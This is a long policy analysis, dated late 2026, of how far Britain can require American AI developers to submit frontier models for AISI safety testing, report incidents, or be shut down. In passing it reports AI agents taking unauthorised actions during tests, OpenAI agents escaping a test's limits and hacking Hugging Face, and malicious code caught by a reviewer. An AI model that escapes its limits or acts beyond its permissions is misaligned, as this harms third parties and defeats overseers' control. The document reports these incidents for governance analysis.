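On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Only certain American organisations received the model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible", according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

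The decision caused concern in Whitehall, but the Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. The same week, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale on 3 September. If Washington had already asked both companies to hold back their models, the request did not stop OpenAI from giving AISI access to Astra.

Anthropic may have had its own reasons for leaving AISI out. AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 when that model too was limited to American organisations, so a restricted release alone does not explain the decision. eWeek notes that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in AISI's tests that summer. Anthropic had since paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its controls, and AISI's riskiest hacking tests were also on hold.

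Politico offered another explanation on 24 September, reporting that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Politico's sources thought Anthropic had so far complied. Neither company would comment.

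A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Asked why, the official replied, "Because they're American companies", and described the practice as existing policy for every new frontier model. A government that expects a model to find holes in its software has reason to want a head start. But AISI had tested both Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, which casts doubt on whether the policy was always so strict. American agencies might have tested those models first and finished in time for AISI to test them before release too.

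The order of testing matters because the time before a launch is short. Suppose a company finishes a model three weeks before release. AISI needs up to two weeks to run automated tests and write a report, so it can finish if it starts at once. If American agencies take the first two weeks, AISI has one week left and the company has no time to fix any problems AISI finds. Asking AISI to go second can therefore mean that it doesn't test the model before release at all.

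That may have happened on 22 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request covered these models. AISI could still use them once they were on sale, like any other customer, but by then it was too late to have weaknesses fixed before the public could exploit them.

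Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Ministers argued mostly in private. Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer as prime minister, met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before Politico's story, but no published account says whether they discussed AISI.

### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request and that American developers could again show AISI their models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried Reuters' summary of the story. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters.

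The request's withdrawal was reported only 17 days after the request itself, but the interruption may have lasted longer. Anthropic's models were unavailable to AISI for about 40 days, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. AISI had certainly resumed testing unreleased models by 10 November, when it began its main hacking test of GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
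|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Yes |

### Why did Washington change its mind?

British diplomacy is the only published explanation for the return of access. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that access returned after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. The claim is plausible, but British officials had an interest in taking the credit, and no American official has confirmed it.

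Lobbying had failed to win Britain an exemption in June, even with the prime minister involved. Washington had much less to lose by agreeing in October. An exemption in June would have given millions of people in Britain access to a model Washington considered unsafe, whereas the October decision gave access only to one government laboratory whose work Washington already knew. *C* in the earlier test for leverage had therefore become very small, so even mild British pressure could have been enough. If Narayan's lobbying did work, that would not show that Britain could win a concession that Washington had more to lose by granting.

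The companies may have lobbied too. They benefit from AISI's advice, and Anthropic had said publicly that it wanted to extend Mythos 5.1 to international partners, though it did not mention AISI. The administration had also changed course in June after negotiating with a company. But there is no public evidence that either company asked the administration to drop the September request.

American agencies also benefited from AISI's work, which gave them a free, experienced second opinion. AISI's tighter security might also have reassured anyone in Washington worried about the summer's incident. The timing fits, but no official has publicly given either reason. American agencies could in any case have kept using AISI's published results without letting it test models early.

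Reuters saw the reversal as a sign that the administration was softening its position on international AI safety. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. That is some evidence of a wider change, but a government can demand more information from its own companies without wanting foreigners to test their products. Butcher points out that Trump was still arguing that developers should largely police themselves. Explaining the reversal by a softer policy would also be circular, because the reversal is itself much of the evidence for that policy.

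Washington may also have had little reason left to maintain its request. It had asked the companies to wait only until American agencies had done their tests, and by 11 October the models launched on 22 September had been on sale for almost three weeks. But the Telegraph described a change that also covered future models, so the request does not seem to have simply expired.

Most likely, Britain asked for something Washington by then had little to lose by granting, at a time when the administration was already reconsidering its AI policy. Public evidence can't show whether Washington would have done the same without being asked. Britain does not appear to have promised to keep quiet in return, because Narayan was preparing to say in a speech the following day that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

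### Why a request was enough

Both companies had seen from the June order what Washington could do to them. Fortune (2026) reported that, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the US government after a request from the administration. By September Anthropic also had to consider the clause that let the Commerce Department bring back the controls.

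Anthropic had more to lose by defying Washington than by making AISI wait. A recent funding round had valued the company at $965 billion, and it had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. Another 18 days without its best model could have driven away customers and frightened investors. By making AISI wait, it lost some expert advice and some goodwill in London. Washington did not even have to state its threat, because the events of June had made it credible, and AISI had no way to penalize Anthropic.

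A request is also harder to challenge than an order. Bloomberg published the June letter within four days, and two days later four members of Congress from both parties demanded an explanation. Kessler then had to answer questions about it at a hearing. The September request had no published text, and the only American explanation came from an unnamed official. Because it was a request, British ministers had no legal error or expired deadline to point to.

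Coleman and Lawrence describe the result as a "de facto licensing regime", in which using the most capable models requires Washington's consent. That description is too broad for models on general sale, such as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic made generally available in September while keeping Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version, for American organisations. But it fits AISI's position well, because AISI needs the versions that are not on sale, while the developer can still change them. No published agreement stops Washington from making the same request before the next launch.

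## What can British law require of an American AI company?

Parliament could make safety testing a condition of selling an AI model in Britain, wherever the developer is based, but it had not done so as of early December 2026. No statute gives AISI access to models before their release or requires frontier developers to report dangerous incidents to it.

### The laws that already apply

American AI companies must already obey British law when they deal with people in Britain. Under data protection law, a company that misuses personal information can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social networks, search engines and similar services to tackle illegal content, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

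The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) called this body of law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody coordinating them. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress. The gap is wider for frontier safety, because these laws mostly deal with what a product does to people once they are using it. None of them requires a developer to show, before release, that its model would not help someone attack a power station.

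The reporting rules have a similar gap. A power company must tell its regulator about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours, but the developer of the AI that caused it has no such duty. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the hack in September, asking what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

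### A bill promised since 2024

Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that in 2024 the Commons science committee called on the next government to name any developers that had refused the institute early access. Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech repeated the promise but did not list a bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would follow within a year. It would make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

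The bill never appeared. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. By that summer ministers were talking about a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant a delay of at least another year.

Andy Burnham's government, which took office in July 2026, has not committed to any particular intervention on AI. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, the AI minister Narayan (2026) wrote only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban,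 No 10 says no*, the government rejected the most drastic proposal, a ban on superintelligence that more than 70 MPs and peers supported.

Britain kept AISI's early access without a law requiring it. In October the minister told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the developers and the US government to retain that access (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). By then AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

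Burnham went further on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister proposed four principles:

- people should be able to control AI at every level and intervene when it goes wrong
- developers should be open about risks and report incidents rapidly
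- independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies
- AI should serve good ends, with the models concentrated in the hands of "good actors"

He followed this with a letter to the committee the same day, Burnham (2026), *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*. But he presented the principles as the start of a conversation about global rules, to continue while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Its summit is in Manchester in November 2027, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

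Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a British legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it imposed one. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access if Britain created a new regulator (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Reynolds said that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

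Parliament has the power to pass such a law. Reynolds objects that the companies might respond by leaving, which is a claim about leverage. Byrne disagrees, arguing that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

### The clause in the cyber bill

While ministers were turning down an AI bill, they moved to add AI powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, health and water. The government tabled the amendment on 19 October 2026. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its purpose is to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats.

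Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. On this reading, if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the developer could count as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or make it run the tests itself, and penalise it for refusing, wherever it was based. Smith opposes the clause and has reason to stress its reach, but both descriptions can be true, because a government can seek a broad power for a modest purpose. Later ministers may use it for other purposes.

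On Smith's reading, this would be the first British statute to apply to frontier developers as such. It would not give AISI a general right to see models before release, because it would apply only when an essential service uses the model. Before it took effect, ministers would have to consult industry and pass secondary legislation, the detailed rules that fill in an Act.

An earlier set of amendments, from August, would let ministers order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, or to disable or remove what they had already installed (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). The government adapted the power from the one it used against Huawei, but dropped the requirement to name the supplier publicly. Ministers could enforce such an order entirely within Britain, because it would bind a British customer, such as a water company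 or hospital supplier, rather than the American developer.

### Ten gaps

The most detailed case for a new law comes from Byrne's committee. In October it questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It published its first report on 18 November.

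The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies these gaps in the British framework:

1. no definition of acceptable harms and risks
2. no statutory powers of access to models
3. no independent verification of safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and companies' own use of unreleased models
5. no required evidence of safety before release
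6. no mandatory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights
9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

The committee wants specific laws for known risks, backed by a general statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It also proposes digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It argues that legislation is needed because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

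A company could satisfy a vague statutory duty to give AISI access to its models by providing an ordinary customer account. The law would have to specify which versions of a model the company must provide, including one without safeguards, and how many weeks before release.

**Verification.** Verification means checking the company's evidence, whereas access lets AISI produce its own. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If a developer claimed, for example, that its monitoring catches nearly all of its agents' misbehaviour, experts working inside the company, as Burnham suggested, could see the records behind that claim. But most of those records are in California, so Britain would need the company's cooperation to send anyone to look at them. Narayan has also promised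 to explore whether British hardware expertise could help verify developers' claims.

**Incidents.** A reporting duty is the easiest of the four for a company to meet, since it doesn't delay products and the company usually knows the facts. Deciding what counts as an incident is the hard part. The malicious code from AISI's tests that summer, for example, was arguably only a near miss, because a reviewer rejected it. Narayan said in October that the government was considering how the cyber bill could cover near misses.

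A power to halt deployment would let the government overrule a company when the two disagree. OpenAI alone decided, for example, that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. With this power, a minister could have kept the model off sale in Britain until AISI agreed, although a ban might be hard to enforce.

### How a country binds a company based abroad

Britain, like any country, can set conditions on what foreign companies sell within its borders. European regulators used this power to get Boeing, an American company, to make changes to the 737 MAX. The committee describes the American and Chinese firms behind most leading AI models as outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach", which is true of their laboratories but much less true of their sales.

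At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI had no office in Italy, but it blocked Italian users from ChatGPT rather than defy the order. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The changes cost OpenAI little, and it kept its other markets throughout.

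British fines are harder to enforce against an American company with no assets in Britain, because American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. In October 2025 Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan, which has no British office, refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in a Washington court. Fines would be easier to enforce against the big AI companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, and all of them have British customers whose payments a court could interrupt.

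The government can also bind a company by contract, without any new law. A department that buys an AI service could insist that AISI test each major update before civil servants use it, and could end the contract if the supplier refused. Such a clause would be easy to enforce, but it would cover only what the government buys, and a department that relied heavily on the supplier might hesitate to end the contract.

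### What the European Union can do

The EU AI Act comes closest to the law the committee wants. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, and developers based elsewhere must appoint a representative there. The strictest duties apply to models that may pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Grok 4's training took about fifty times that many.

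Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply.

| | Britain, December 2026 | European Union |
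|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary | The European Commission can demand access to evaluate a model, including to its source code |
| Independent verification | Voluntary | The Commission can appoint outside experts; the code also calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Incident reports | No duty specific to frontier developers | Required; the code sets first deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
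| Power to stop a model | None specific to AI models | The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Maximum fine | None specific to AI models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaching them until 2 August 2026. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's cases against technology companies often take more than a year, so it may be some time before anyone knows how firmly it will use these powers.

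Even the EU does not make companies wait for approval before releasing a model. A developer must assess its own model and submit its documents, and the Commission can investigate if those documents are inadequate or its scientific advisers warn of a risk. A British rule that made AISI test every frontier model before release would be stricter than the European one. Requiring companies to share with Britain the safety reports they already write for the EU would add very little work.

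Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Companies do hold products back, which partly supports Reynolds's worry, but about nine in ten releases still reached the EU without a delay. Britain's figure was 7% without any AI Act, so the European law can explain only part of the EU's figure. Data protection and competition rules probably explain some of it too.

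### Apple and the encrypted backups

In January 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to make encrypted customer data available to British investigators. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts a customer's online backups so that even Apple cannot read them. The Home Office issued it under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which forbids a company to reveal that it has received such an order. The Washington Post revealed the order in February and reported that it covered Apple's customers worldwide.

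Apple did not build the access. Two weeks after the story appeared, it stopped offering the feature to new customers in Britain but kept selling iPhones there. It also challenged the order before a tribunal. An AI company that disliked a rule could similarly keep its newest model out of Britain while continuing to sell the older ones.

The American government objected strongly to the order. President Trump compared it to something China would do, and members of Congress suggested reviewing Britain's data-sharing agreement under the CLOUD Act. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a way to access Americans' data.

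The Financial Times reported that October that the Home Office had issued Apple a new order in September, this time limited to British users. The US government had therefore protected its own citizens, but Britain was still pressing Apple over British users. The British public had lost a security feature, with no publicly known gain for British investigators.

### Grok and the Online Safety Act

Britain has resisted American pressure more successfully over the Online Safety Act. The US government wanted the Act changed and raised it in the dispute that stalled the Tech Prosperity Deal, but Parliament has not repealed or suspended it.

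The law was tested directly in January 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children and posted them on X. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Ministers said they would support blocking the site if Ofcom asked, and Sarah Rogers, an American State Department official, warned that nothing was "off the table" if Britain blocked it. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

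Ofcom does not deserve all the credit, because Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok and California's attorney general had opened his own inquiry. But Britain did not drop the investigation under American pressure, and in February its government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

Britain dropped the part of its order to Apple that covered the data of people in the United States. Its action against X, which concerned what the site showed to people in Britain, survived. Two cases can't establish a rule, and the outcomes may also differ because more people defend encryption than fake nude images. Still, the cases suggest that a British demand is more likely to survive if it affects only people in Britain. The effects of a required test before release would be hard to limit in this way, because companies usually want to launch a model everywhere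 at once.

### What would a month's delay cost?

As an illustration with assumed figures, suppose an AI company has revenue of £40 billion a year, 4% of it from Britain, and keeps half of its revenue after paying to run its models. Leaving Britain would then cost it £800 million a year. Suppose also that it releases four major models a year, that each would raise its revenue by 10%, and that Britain requires a month of testing before each release, which costs the company £5 million each time.

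The company could respond by delaying each model in Britain alone, or by holding back the worldwide launch until the British test was over.

| Yearly cost to the company | Only Britain waits | The whole world waits |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings lost through four one-month delays | £27 million | £667 million |
| Cost of the tests | £20 million | £20 million |
| Total cost of complying (*C*) | £47 million | £687 million |
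| Cost of losing the British market (*L*) | £800 million | £800 million |
| Chance of a ban above which complying pays (*C* ÷ *L*) | 6% | 86% |

An American AI company should accept a test that delays its release only in Britain, even if it thinks ministers would probably back down from a ban. It should accept a worldwide delay only if it is almost certain that they would impose the ban. If the test took two weeks, a 44% chance of a ban would be enough. The EU's economy is about five times the size of Britain's, so if the company's sales are in proportion, the EU could secure the full worldwide delay if the company saw a 17% chance of a ban.

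The cheaper rule also protects Britain less. If Americans can use a model a month before AISI has finished testing it, most of the world's criminals can too. They could attack British targets from abroad during that month, so any warning from AISI would come too late to help much.

Britain's own loss depends on how many companies leave. The business committee cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year. The low end would be about £12 billion. If one company supplied a third of the AI behind that gain, and customers who switched to a rival kept 80% of the benefit, its departure would cost Britain between £0.8 billion and £2.5 billion a year. If every American developer left and other models could replace only half of the benefit, the loss would be £6 billion to £19 billion a year.

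The threat is credible only if the testing is worth more than that. Suppose a severe AI-enabled attack on Britain would cost £100 billion. A testing law would have to cut the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points to justify losing a single company, and by 6 to 19 points to justify losing them all. AISI already tests most of the leading models voluntarily, so only the extra protection from a law would count towards those reductions. Ministers might well risk a quarrel with one developer, but it is hard to imagine them risking the loss of every developer.

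Competition between the companies helps Britain. If OpenAI accepted the tests and Anthropic left, OpenAI would pick up Anthropic's British customers, so neither would want to leave first. The American government could remove that advantage by telling all the companies to refuse the tests. It could also put their American earnings at risk. If half of the imaginary company's earnings came from the United States, even a 10% chance of losing them would cost it an expected £1 billion a year, more than the whole British market is worth to it.

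## Can Britain stop an AI model from being trained, released or run?

Britain can switch off an AI model running on computers in Britain, and Parliament could ban most open use of a model there. But Britain cannot stop an American company from training or releasing a model in the United States. Even its power over British data centres is of limited use, because companies can do much of the same work elsewhere.

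### Stopping training or release abroad

A government may enforce its laws on another country's territory only with that country's consent. British inspectors therefore cannot enter a data centre in Texas and halt a training run. No treaty gives Britain a say over what American companies train, and Britain has never had a veto over an American AI model like the written one it once had over the American atomic bomb.

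Britain may not know that a company is training a new model. AISI usually receives a model shortly before release, when the developer may already have been using it for its own research for weeks or months. On 30 November Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). That could happen inside a company before AISI saw the model. Two days earlier Burnham had asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their research, but no law required them to tell him.

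Britain has slightly more influence over releases abroad. A bad test result from AISI might persuade a company to wait, and a British testing rule might delay a launch the company had planned for everywhere at once. Neither is a veto, because the company could launch at home and leave Britain out. If it published the model's weights, people in Britain could download them the same day.

### What could a ban in Britain reach?

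Ministers have no general power to ban an AI model, although the Commons business committee wants them to have one. Such a power would work best on organisations. Public bodies would follow instructions, and large companies would rarely risk a fine to keep using a banned product. Apple and Google could remove the model's app from their British stores. DeepSeek's app disappeared from both companies' Italian stores in January 2025, when Italy's data protection authority began questioning the Chinese developer, but people who had already installed it could reportedly keep using it.

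The August amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give ministers a narrower power, to make an organisation disable or stop using a supplier's product. According to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), a minister would have to believe that using the product could put national security at risk, and that the order was necessary and proportionate. The power could cover organisations whose work is essential to the economy or daily life, and their suppliers. Ministers could extend it to new organisations immediately in an emergency, but the extension would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved it. The Bill was not yet law in early December, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that it was due back in the Lords on 7 December.

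Individuals would be harder to control. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user in Leeds appear to be in another country. When Britain began requiring age checks on pornography sites in July 2025, Proton, a VPN provider, reported that sign-ups from Britain rose by more than 1,400%.

Some people would use a banned model without knowing it. A British shop might buy American customer-service software that passes each question to the model. The model's developer might not know that the shop exists. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when it could not tell foreign users from Americans, so it shut out everyone.

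A ban would be even less effective against open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights. Ministers could ban British websites from distributing a model, but they could not recall copies already on private computers.

The same ban would not stop criminals abroad from using the model against British targets. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November, Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. In September the Cabinet Office rejected proposals for an emergency "kill switch", saying Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking a model in Britain would not prevent its development or misuse elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) also quotes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo,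 who thought a switch would do little to protect Britain from superintelligence built in America.

Both are right about threats from abroad, but some dangers would come from Britain's own use of a model. If an AI agent controlling hospitals' computer systems began to malfunction, disconnecting it would protect patients even if the model stayed on sale elsewhere.

### Powers over data centres on British soil

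Britain has full physical control over a data centre within its borders. Police can enter the building and engineers can cut the power, but it is difficult to find a law that lets them do so in time.

| Power | When the government can use it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning permission | Mainly before construction | Refuse the site or attach conditions |
| Grid connection | Mainly before the site opens | Delay the site or limit its power |
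| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | When someone buys control of a company, land or other assets | Block or undo the purchase, or attach conditions |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, clause 43 (not yet law) | When a threat to the operator's systems puts national security at risk | Order the operator to deal with it |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | When an emergency threatens serious damage to people, the environment or national security | Make temporary rules, probably including a shutdown |

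Planning and grid rules affect what companies build more than what they run in their data centres. Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues explain in *Data centres* (2026) that English councils must give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, and that developers can ask for a minister to decide instead. Once a site is running, a council can close it only by a slow procedure that requires a minister's approval and compensation for the owner. Most large sites have backup generators that can run for a day or more if the grid supply stops. Under an October 2026 scheme, the government will let "exceptionally strategic" data centres generate their own power while they wait for a grid connection, which will get them running sooner but reduce the government's leverage over them.

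The cyber bill would make Ofcom the regulator of medium and large data centres that serve other companies, and of very large ones that companies run for themselves, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). But the bill is mainly meant to protect data centres from attack, and its Clause 43 would fit poorly if a data centre was working properly and the danger came from the model it was running.

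The August amendments might fill that gap by letting ministers order a data centre to disable another company's model. They cover products "provided by another person", so it is less clear that they would work against Google running its own model on its own machines. A separate company within the Google group might count as "another person".

Some MPs and peers wanted a more direct power. Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would have let ministers shut down a data centre, or an AI system it was running, in an emergency. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and practise shutting down. They could have asked the High Court to cancel an order or award compensation. Members of several parties supported the amendment, but the Commons had not considered it by early June. In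 the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power, which he called a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

Sobel's text had an important gap. The AI system causing the emergency had to be available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so a model that escaped its developer's control during training, before anyone else could use it, would not have qualified.

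Whittaker's *Preparing for AI emergencies* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government did "not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". This may slightly overstate the problem, because the Civil Contingencies Act allows very broad emergency rules for up to 30 days at a time. But ministers did not use those powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and they would struggle to justify using them against a model that had not yet done any harm. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government was still developing plans for responding to AI agents that cause serious harm.

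Singapore is taking a more direct approach by licensing data centres. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence under a law passed in October. Operators that break their economic promises may also face action. Britain could use a licence to require a tested shutdown procedure, for example. But its government is eager for more data centres. *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026) reports that a minister described them in November as "essential infrastructure". A threat to close them would be hard to reconcile with that policy.

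### How quickly could a company move the work?

A company can move inference within minutes if it has spare machines elsewhere. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a 2-terabyte file, which a connection of 100 gigabits a second can transfer in under three minutes. A large developer usually has copies in several countries already, so it only needs to redirect its users' requests. Answers from Virginia would reach London less than a tenth of a second later than answers from a local machine.

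The effect of closing a company's British data centres depends mainly on how much spare capacity it has elsewhere. If the closure removed 2% of its machines, the rest would have to do about 2% more work. If it removed 10%, they would have to do 11% more, which could be difficult at busy times. Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, argues that a country or group of countries able to take 10% of the world's inference capacity offline could raise prices everywhere, much as a small oil exporter can. Britain is far from that position. All its data centres together have about 2 gigawatts of capacity, most of it for ordinary computing, while Leicht puts a single American campus that Amazon is building for Anthropic at 2.2 gigawatts.

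Training is harder to move midway, mainly because the company has to find tens of thousands of suitable chips that nobody else is using. If a 100-day run stopped after 60 days and the only free cluster was half as powerful, the remaining work would take 80 days instead of 40. The company would also need time to adapt its software to the new machines. It would have to copy the weights and the records that the training software uses to adjust them. For the same model, these might come to 28 terabytes, which would take about 40 minutes to send. Training data might take a few more hours.

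Stopping a large training run in Britain could therefore set a developer back by weeks or months. But Britain has no known site large enough for a frontier run, and a developer worried about British intervention could train elsewhere from the start. Companies can also divide a run among several sites, as Google did with the first Gemini Ultra model in 2023. Closing the British site might then only slow the run. As with American airbases, the effect of a British refusal depends on how much worse the next best site is.

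### Could officials tell what a data centre was computing?

Officials could probably tell a large training run from ordinary inference, but not identify the model from outside the building. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use tends to rise and fall at the same time. Inference sends more data out of the building and increases when customers are awake. The two are becoming harder to tell apart because developers now also train models by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks, which looks much like inference.

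The owner of the building may not know much more. Some data centres rent out only space and electricity, and the customers lock up their own machines. A cloud company knows who is renting its chips, but encryption can hide the customer's data and model from it.

Officials will not learn much about this from the cyber bill either. Operators will have to register details such as names and addresses (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 13*, 2026) and report serious cyber incidents within 24 hours. Ofcom could ask for more information, but mainly to check that the data centre is secure.

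Better evidence would have to come from the chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing. Inspectors would later get a full record of the training run from the developer and repeat parts of it to see whether the results matched the snapshots. This could expose a false account of a run, but it would require cooperation from chip makers such as Nvidia, which is American. Without such a system, Britain could close a data centre on suspicion but might never learn whether the suspicion was right.

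### What does Britain control at Google DeepMind?

Google DeepMind is the only leading developer with its headquarters in Britain. Its London staff give Parliament more practical ways to inspect the company than Parliament has with OpenAI or Anthropic. A law could let officials enter DeepMind's offices, question its researchers and demand records that those researchers can open from their desks. The law could also protect staff who report a danger.

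Staff have some influence, since Google would struggle to replace them quickly. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 were seeking to join a union, partly because they objected to Google's military work. But ministers cannot direct how staff use that influence.

Chatham House calls Britain's failure to stop DeepMind's sale to a foreign company "a major strategic loss" and recommends that countries give themselves the power to block such sales. Britain now has that power under the National Security and Investment Act, but the Act covers only deals completed since 12 November 2020, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Blocking the sale might not have produced a British rival to Google, because DeepMind relied on Google for money and computers and lost £477 million in 2019.

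Ministers could still use the Act against a new deal, such as an attempt by Google to sell the company. They can also intervene when someone acquires technology without buying a company. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing camera technology to a company in Beijing. In principle, they could examine a transfer of software from Google's British subsidiary to its American parent. But Google probably already has the right to use whatever the subsidiary invents, in which case there would be no new acquisition to block.

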